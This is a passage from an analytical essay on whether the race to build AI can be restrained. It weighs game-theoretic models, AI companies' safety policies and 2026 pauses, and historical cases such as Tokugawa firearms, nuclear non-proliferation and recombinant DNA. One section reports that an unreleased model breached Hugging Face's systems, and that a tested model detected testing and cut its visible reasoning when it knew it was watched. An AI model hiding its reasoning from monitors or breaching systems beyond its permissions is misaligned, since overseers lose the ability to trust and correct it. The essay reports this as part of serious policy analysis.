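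More generally, a power gains by developing alone if *q* is below 0.10, and gains by joining a rival that is already developing if *p* − *q* is below 0.10. The table omits the case where each power wants to develop only if the other does not, as when *q* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.20. Joint restraint breaks down here too, but probably only one power develops. In this example, P2 holds when *q* is below 0.10 and fails when it is above.

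Neither power knows the true value of *q*, so each acts on its own estimate. P2 therefore depends on how dangerous the powers believe the technology to be and on whether they agree. Suppose one power accepts the figures in the top row of the table and the other accepts those in the middle row. The optimistic power will develop the technology whatever the other does. The worried power will then expect to lose 24 if it develops the technology and 25 if it doesn't, so it will develop it too. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one is optimistic enough to start.

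The size of the advantage matters as much as the danger. If developing alone brought a payoff of 50 instead of 10, a power would do it at any risk below 50 percent. If a government thinks defeat by its rival would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, it will race at almost any level of risk. This is how P1 supports P2. It is also why a claim that AI will bring its owners overwhelming power makes restraint harder, even if the claim also makes AI sound dangerous.

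The example also assumes that the two powers decide only once. If they faced the prisoner's dilemma again every year, each could threaten to develop the technology in every later year if the other ever did. Breaking the agreement would then bring 5 in the first year and a loss of 8 in every later year. The threat deters both powers if they give each year's payoff at least 5/13, or about 38 percent, of the weight they give to the payoff of the year before. It works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it fails if a single year's lead is decisive, because the loser could no longer retaliate. The threat is a kind of enforcement, so it is compatible with P2, but it counts against P3 because the powers would be enforcing the agreement themselves.

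### Grace on whether AI is an arms race

Grace's argument that AI need not be an arms race has the same structure. In her version of an ordinary arms race, building weapons uses up one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, worth ten units. A player who builds alone gains 9 units, and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. In her "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anybody builds, and each builder loses one more. Neither player then has a reason to build, even if the other does.

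AI could fall anywhere between these. Let *d* be the chance that building destroys everyone. With Grace's payoffs, if the other player holds back, building has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*d* and holding back yields 0, so building is better only if *d* is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, building yields −1 − 10*d* and holding back yields −10, so building is better until *d* reaches 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best by copying the other.

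These thresholds are much higher than the 10 percent in the worked example because Grace's model treats a catastrophe as no worse for a player than losing the race. She says she made up the numbers. It is more natural to think that extinction would be far worse than losing, which greatly lowers the threshold. If the worked example set the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 instead of 100, developing alone would be a bad choice at any risk above 1 percent. Grace wrote in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys seemed to put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. A power that believed the risk was 5 percent would be better off developing alone if a catastrophe were ten times as bad as losing the race, but worse off if it were a hundred times as bad.

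Grace's friends argue that racing can make sense even when the risk is high. If the rival is going to build powerful AI anyway, and people might survive it, they think it matters a great deal whose values shape the future. Grace doubts that foreign values would turn out much worse than local ones. She also built a simple model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other.

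In one run of that model, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and AI that does not share its makers' goals has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The rival is also somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best strategy in this run is to put everything into safety, even though the conditions seem to favor racing and this choice reduces the chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. The safety work makes the rival's system half as safe as it could be, which is worth more than a 50 percent chance of winning with an unsafe system.

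Grace says her models are flawed and claims only that the right choice is not obvious. Her result also depends on the player caring more about the state of the world than about winning. A company's shareholders gain little from a competitor's safe success, so the models fit a public-spirited government better than a business. Even so, they undermine the common assumption that a reckless rival is enough to justify going faster.

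### Rivals in the companies' safety rules

AI companies are a good test of P2 because several say that AI is dangerous and that they would like to slow down. Two have also written down what they will do if their rivals are less careful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on how it handles dangerous capabilities, lets it relax its requirements after a competitor's risky release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but OpenAI also set conditions for using it. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

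The clause supports P2 because it shows that OpenAI did not want to be bound by strict rules while a competitor ignored them. The condition about overall risk resembles *p* − *q* in the worked example, the extra danger that a second developer adds. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, another release may add little risk, and OpenAI can then relax its rules. But the conditions also limit how far OpenAI would follow a reckless competitor, and the clause concerns the safeguards on a powerful system, not whether to develop one.

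Anthropic had made a stronger promise in the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by capability and set out the protections that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version that replaced this pledge with what Semafor describes as a set of more flexible responses.

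Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

This is among the clearest evidence for P2, since a company had promised to hold back alone and withdrew the promise because of its rivals. But the policy's argument differs from the prisoner's dilemma, because Anthropic argued that a pause could make the world less safe, not that it would cost the company money. Even a company with no interest in profit could accept that argument if it believed it was more careful than its competitors. Every company can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them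 will pause.

The change also concerned one company's promise, whereas P2 is about rivals acting together. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulatory input. AI companies might still slow down if rules applied to everyone.

### Pauses in August and September 2026

Within months, OpenAI did hold back alone. In August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached a critical level of ability in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company changed several safety practices and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. At the same time, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks.

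In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses show that a company can restrain itself despite competition. OpenAI had capable rivals, yet it stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months without being forced to by any outside authority. The August pause also fits the idea that beliefs about danger determine what rivals do, because it followed new evidence that OpenAI's own systems were dangerous.

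But the pauses were limited, and OpenAI did not forgo anything. Rodriguez reports that the people testing Astra found that, about half the time, it could tell it was being tested. When someone told it they were reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. As P2 would lead one to expect, OpenAI accepted a short delay but did not give up the product.

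### Amodei's plan and the response to it

Amodei's September essay divides restraint into steps according to who has to take part. Anthropic took the first step on its own, committing to give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to what employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. The next step is common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which require AI companies in democratic countries to act together. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons. The last step requires coordination with authoritarian governments.

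The plan matches P2 closely. Anthropic acts alone where doing so would barely weaken its position in the race, and asks for coordination where acting alone would weaken it a lot. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. But he did not want to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that passing laws can take time and that companies can and should work together voluntarily to set standards in the meantime. He expects this to go better if permanent evaluators can verify what each company does. If he is right, verification could serve part of the purpose that P2 assigns to enforcement.

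Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. One company's unilateral step thus led its main rival to follow within hours, the opposite of what happens in a prisoner's dilemma. But the step required little sacrifice, and carrying it out has proved harder than promising it. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. Competition therefore hinders even efforts to check what competitors are doing.

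Musk also agreed with Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could, however, choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Withholding a finished model would protect the public from some misuse of it, but it would not slow the race much, because a company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

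Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A general slowdown would roughly preserve each company's position, so the leader has less to lose from it than the companies behind. Amodei's proposal is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices than the same proposal from a company that was behind.

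### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic did make a sacrifice in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model for six weeks or more, chiefly so that it could secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

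He called six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These figures suggest that a company can give up part of its lead and remain a leader, but cannot do so every few months unless its rivals slow down too.

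The delay is also smaller than it sounds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. According to WPXI, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at twice last year's speed but lost six full weeks would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress.

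Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish a company for delay, but it does not prove that they reward caution, since a single day's price can move for many reasons.

In his November essay, Amodei describes a way restraint might benefit a company, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

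If this is true, competition can also select for caution, and P1 leaves something out. A company gains by developing a powerful technology, but it may also gain from a reputation for care. Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company has the most influence when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. The mechanism also depends on a company having something to offer. Employees and customers may prefer the more careful of two AI companies, but they cannot easily reward a company for not developing AI.

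Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei considers this a small first step toward a speed limit. He wants legislation for stronger measures, including rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

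Altman and Brockman published their statement the same day. OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and a rule that developers must show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and other tests to decide where a model stands. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

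OpenAI says it wants shared standards because it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable ones. That information would help in a stag hunt, where each side is willing to hold back if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where going ahead is the better choice whatever rivals do. OpenAI backed up its proposal by publishing its own progress in perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive. But it also says that standards must not put cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage, as a standard that rivals could ignore would. Its position therefore fits a stag hunt only if it is sincere about preferring mutual restraint.

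It is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic would stop developing AI if their rivals did, because both want to continue. OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, although it says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined, and suspects he would say no. If so, Anthropic's continued development is weak evidence for P2, because the company would go ahead even without rivals.

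## Technologies given up or restricted, with and without a single government

AI companies are therefore an awkward test of P2, but it can also be tested against historical cases. People have several times held back from technologies they could have developed and might have gained from, sometimes under one government that ruled them all and sometimes with no authority above them.

### What makes a case a fair test

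A case should meet four conditions to bear on P2 and P3:

- The technology was feasible.
- It offered a real advantage to whoever developed it.
- Those who could have developed it held back.
- Their restraint lasted longer than an ordinary delay.

A case tests P2 only if those who held back were also rivals, since people who are not competing have little reason to break an agreement.

AI Impacts, a research group Grace has led, collects cases of this kind. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would not directly affect them. This criterion is stricter than P2 requires, since rivals who hold back out of fear for themselves have also forgone the technology.

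Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has gathered a broader set of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes some of them. Several would fail the test. People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733, but apparently nobody had thought of it, so they did not forgo it. Maas links the decline of early electric cars to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, though weak batteries may explain it just as well. In another case, the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed mechanised sawmills was enough to make investors in England neglect them for centuries, though the potential gains were modest.

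Some of the best-known cases are centuries old, which raises the question of whether they have any bearing on modern industrial states. In *No True Scotland*, Maas accepts that recent history is usually more informative, but he finds no principled way to exclude premodern societies altogether. Premodern Japan and China are useful here because each had a single government over a large territory, so they show what such a government could and could not do.

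### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them by the thousands. The Tokugawa shogunate, a military government, ruled the whole country from 1603 to 1867. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. If he were right, Japan would be a striking example of P3, because rivals would have given up a decisive weapon once one authority ruled them all.

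Historians of Japan mostly reject the claim. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) uses Japanese archival research to show that people of every class owned firearms throughout the period. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. Peasants used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639. The government mainly restricted carrying swords, to set the warrior class apart, and it punished private violence severely.

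Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation at any given time. Japan had around 30 million people for much of the period, so there would have been about one gun for every 150 to 200 people.

The shogunate did restrict gunmaking. According to the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, in 1607 it required gunmakers to move to a single town and clear every order with the government. It then approved almost no orders except its own, and paid the gunmakers even when they had nothing to make. For most of the 18th century it ordered 35 large guns and 250 small ones at a time. If those were yearly orders, the town would have needed 35 years to equip the 10,000 gunners in one 1575 battle.

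Historians disagree about why gunmaking declined. The same post quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the government ended their manufacture and development to keep them from the regional lords. Both could be partly right, because the government that restricted guns had also brought the peace, and lords who could no longer fight each other had less reason to want better weapons.

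Japan therefore kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. The matchlock, which fires when a burning cord touches the powder, remained the main Japanese firearm for more than three centuries while Western armies adopted newer designs. This supports the idea behind P3, that one authority can end the competition that drives a technology's progress. But this authority could not stop everyone. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a page from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and set up a works that produced guns until the 19th century.

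The shogunate also had no power over foreigners. By the mid-19th century it worried that its weapons had fallen far behind and was urging the lords to make their own guns. American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and returned the next year, when Japan signed a treaty that opened two ports. A government that rules all the competitors in one country can hold a technology back for a long time, but only while stronger foreign competitors stay away.

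### Ocean-going fleets in Ming China

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming dynasty sent seven expeditions under Admiral Zheng He as far as the Persian Gulf and East Africa. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014), a typical voyage had more than 300 ships and 28,000 people. After an eight-year-old emperor came to the throne in 1435, his officials closed the naval offices and broke up the great ships or converted them into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

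Historians commonly explain this by the enormous cost of the voyages, and some add that the court cared more about the Mongols on its northern border. Another explanation is a struggle over money inside the government. Officials had to fund the voyages, while the emperor's eunuchs controlled the goods that came back. The timing of the voyages fits this second explanation well. They stopped in 1421 when officials protested, started again when the emperor felt strong enough, stopped when he died in 1424, and resumed in the 1430s under his grandson, who had a similar character.

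On any of these accounts, China gave up its fleets for reasons other than fear of them, and few at court seem to have thought that they were giving up a military advantage. The case shows how much can depend on one decision, as Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). A change of power at one court ended the voyages for all of China, whereas in Europe Christopher Columbus could take his plan to the Spanish monarchs after the king of Portugal had turned him down. When there are many independent rulers, a refusal by one stops very little, as P2 and P3 would predict.

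Private shipping was harder to stop. In 1371 the first Ming emperor had already forbidden his subjects, on pain of death, to build ocean-going ships or travel abroad without permission, but merchants kept trading. *Introduction: China and the East Asia Maritime Region*, a research review, reports that smuggling had almost entirely displaced official trade by the early 16th century. The court partly lifted the ban in 1567. By then, according to Weapons and Warfare's *South-East Asian Exploration*, a popular history page, shipbuilders had lost the design of the large war junks, and pirates in much worse ships were raiding the coast.

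Smugglers and pirates therefore undid the policy before any foreign navy did. Historians used to say that Ming China missed its opportunity at sea and that the arrival of the Portuguese was a sharp break. Many now reject both ideas, because Chinese trade remained extensive and the Europeans had to adapt to local practices. No European navy forced China to open its ports until the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, four centuries after Zheng He's last voyage.

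### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the new bacteria would escape and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from tumour-causing viruses. Berg had already postponed one such experiment of his own.

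The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. No authority enforced the pause, and no serious violation came to light. The scientists were rivals, since the first to publish would win the credit. But they worked in a small community and could see much of what the others were doing, and many of them were afraid of the experiments. In the terms of the worked example, they were probably in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

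In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines. These still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes in discussing precedents for restricting AI research. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. In 1977 a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. This caused a scandal when it became known, although nobody was hurt. The institutes relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

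This is good evidence that rivals can pause without an enforcer, which counts against the strictest reading of P2. It is weak evidence that they can halt a technology, because the scientists paused only some experiments for seven months and all expected to resume them. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and a large industry followed.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

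Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials worried that cheap biological weapons would help weaker states more than their own country. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

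The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

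P2 predicts this outcome well. Two rivals promised to give up a technology, nothing enforced the promise, and the Soviet Union broke it throughout the convention's first 17 years. The Soviet programme recruited some of the country's best molecular biologists to use the methods that Berg and his colleagues had asked the world to treat with caution.

However, the American response fits P2 less well. American officials suspected cheating from about 1980 but did not restart their own offensive programme. They could do without one because biological weapons would have added little to what they had. The case also gives P3 little support. The convention had no means of detecting violations, and inspectors could have provided one without anything close to a world government. The Soviet Union might well have refused to admit them in 1972. But it did accept American inspectors at its missile sites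 under a treaty signed in 1987, so even superpowers at the height of their rivalry will sometimes agree to inspections.

### Nuclear weapons and missile defence

Of the technologies discussed here, nuclear weapons most clearly offer a real advantage. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, about seven did. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

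Many more states could have had nuclear weapons. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered. If nine states still have the weapons, then 22 to 29 programmes, or between 71 and 76 percent, either never produced weapons or ended in disarmament. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990. The percentage somewhat overstates restraint, because a government can easily give up a programme it has only considered.

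The main agreement behind this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Powerful states did much of the enforcing. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for a bomb, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when it discovered they were working on one.

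The system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Iraq joined, but inspectors learned only after the 1991 Gulf War how far its secret nuclear programme had advanced. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Most states have nonetheless forgone nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons in existence, for more than half a century without a world government. This contradicts P3 if P3 is about states in general. But the states that did most of the enforcing kept their own nuclear weapons, so rivals never jointly gave them up. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan failed, and AI researchers mostly treat its failure as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

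The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each could defend no more than two sites, which they reduced to one in 1974. They also promised not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each feared that a working defence would tempt the other to strike first, and that both would build more missiles to get through it. They used satellites to check each other's compliance. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar station at Krasnoyarsk, but admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the station down. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

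No authority stood above these two rivals, and the treaty covered development as well as use. Each held back because of the threat that the other would respond, as in the repeated version of the worked example. The treaty is therefore perhaps the best single counterexample to P3. Its weakness as a counterexample is that nobody knew whether an effective shield was possible. Maas credits risk concerns and treaty commitments with keeping the United States from pursuing space-based systems such as Project Excalibur, which would have used nuclear explosions to power X-ray lasers. But Excalibur also had serious technical problems, and interest in a space shield faded when the Soviet Union collapsed.

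### Human cloning, genome editing and mirror life

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have done it, but never produced any evidence. Many countries ban human cloning, while the United States has no federal law against it. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. National laws, fear of deformed children and the near-certain end of a scientist's career have been enough to deter scientists. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the same basic method as Dolly, so technical difficulty alone no longer easily explains the restraint.

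There is one known breach of the restrictions on editing the genes of human embryos in ways that any resulting children would pass on to their own descendants. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The authorities also confirmed that a third edited child had been born. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions.

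Grace thinks human genetic technologies would make the countries that pursued them more competitive. He Jiankui's conviction supports her view that national governments can enforce similar rules separately. It also shows that such enforcement can fail to prevent a violation, since the court punished him after the children had been born. Three edited children do not endanger anyone else, so the world could tolerate the failure. If a single violation could cause a catastrophe, punishing it afterwards would be useless. The restraint may also be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

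A newer case is "mirror" bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria made from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could then spread without control. The scientists recommended that nobody try to make such bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal.

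They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so the case does not yet meet the conditions of feasibility or duration. It does show people acting before a technology exists, which supporters of a halt to superintelligence also hope to do. But mirror bacteria offer no obvious profit or military advantage to whoever makes them first, and most of the field's benefits come from mirror molecules, which scientists can make without creating mirror life.

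### The cases compared

| Technology | Feasible | Advantage to a holder | Who held back | What held them back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better firearms in Japan | Yes | Large in war, small in peace | Regional lords, with exceptions | One government | About 250 years |
| Ocean-going fleets in China | Yes | Disputed | The court, but not smugglers | One government | Over a century |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Scientific credit, later profit | Biologists | Fear and other scientists | Seven months |
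| Biological weapons | Yes | Small for nuclear powers | Most states, but not the Soviet Union | A treaty without inspectors | Since 1975 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Very large | Most states, but not the strongest | Inspections, allies and threats | Since 1970 |
| Missile defence | Doubtful | Possibly large | Two superpowers | Fear of the other's response | 30 years |
| Human cloning | Probably | Small | Apparently everyone | National laws and stigma | Since 1997 |
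| Heritable genome editing | Yes, with medical risks | Small so far | Nearly everyone | National laws and stigma | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | Small | Scientists in the field | Fear and funders | Since 2024 |

No case fully meets every condition. Everyone held back only when a technology's advantage was small, distant or doubtful, and the strongest states went ahead when it was very large and certain.

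### Whether people gave up anything valuable

The table therefore seems to confirm Barnett and colleagues' view that prevention works only where a technology brings no quick and overwhelming advantage. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases in which the value was much larger than in cloning. The most extreme is geoengineering, which would mean cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, a return of 100 to 10,000 times. Yet no country has done it, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

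In the other two cases, regulation made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and ethics boards discouraged trials that would have infected volunteers with Covid to test vaccines sooner. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives.

These are large sums. Annual funding for AI was around $100 billion when AI Impacts made the comparison. But the group's main doubt is who would have received the money. A country that cools the planet shares the benefit with everyone, and a drug company receives only part of the value of the lives its vaccine saves.

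Rivalry matters even more than the sums of money involved, because P1 is about an advantage over others. Cooling the planet does not give a country power over its neighbours, and a country that bans nuclear power, as Italy did, can buy electricity from one that doesn't. These cases show that norms and regulators can overcome a very large economic incentive, which many believers in inevitability would not concede, but they are a weak test of what happens when holding back means falling behind an enemy.

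Hindsight can also distort judgments of a weapon's advantage. Maas warns that once a state has decided against a weapon, people tend to conclude that it was never viable and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. Some abandoned weapons looked important at the time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Still, a government with thousands of ordinary nuclear bombs gave up little by not building Teller's.

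### Secret failures and forgotten successes

Another objection is that apparent restraint may hide secret work. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in secret after promising not to, and for years the world believed it might be keeping its promise. AI Impacts cites that programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn. A state could be cloning people today without anyone knowing, though it is hard to see why it would.

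The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, because weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that exist, such as nuclear weapons. Maas therefore expects people to underestimate how often restraint has succeeded. It isn't possible to tell which bias is larger, but secrecy is the more serious problem for a ban on a dangerous technology, because one hidden violation can defeat the ban's purpose even if many past successes have been forgotten.

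The Soviet programme leaked anthrax and attracted suspicion within five years, but it ran for most of two decades before a defector exposed it. Taking that long to expose a secret programme would be far too slow for a technology that advances as quickly as AI.

### Limits on use and limits on development

Many restrictions apply to using a technology but not to developing it. The Japanese kept their guns but seldom fired them at each other, and the nuclear powers have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons but have not used one in war since 1945. Someone could argue that people have often held back from using technologies but very rarely from developing them.

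Several of the cases did restrict development. The 1974 pause stopped experiments, the missile defence treaty banned the development and testing of whole classes of system, and the controls on nuclear material keep most states from building a first bomb. Restrictions on use can also slow development. AI Impacts explains that the cost of a nuclear plant fell by a constant fraction each time the world's nuclear capacity doubled, until about 1970. When regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

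Limits on using AI may be harder to keep than limits on developing it. A government could prohibit dangerous uses of a trained model, but it would then have to watch every group of chips large enough to run one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, concludes that it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all". Precedents for restricting a technology's use are therefore of limited help to anyone planning a halt.

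### How closely the cases resemble AI

AI lacks most of the features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas finds that states and companies more often gave up technologies that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. They also did so more often when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI developers sell each new model while they build the next. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar comparison with nuclear power. A company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, so policymakers will find it harder to win support for strict rules.

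Scientific norms like those that held back geoengineering may also come too late for AI. A taboo works best in a small field where few people have built careers, and even there it can collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

AI Impacts adds two difficulties. An inspector can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. And the harm from most technologies grows with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, a ban that worked as well as nuclear non-proliferation, which has had nine exceptions in 80 years, would not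 be good enough.

Other differences favour restraint. A nuclear bomb threatens mainly the people it is aimed at, but an AI system that its makers cannot control would threaten them as well. The same was true of recombinant DNA and mirror life, where the researchers were among those at risk and led the calls to stop. The most capable AI systems also depend on scarce chips and very large data centres, much as bombs depend on enriched uranium or plutonium. The history of human cloning supports the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that pushing dangerous work outside accepted norms would probably reduce it a good deal, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

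### What is left of P3

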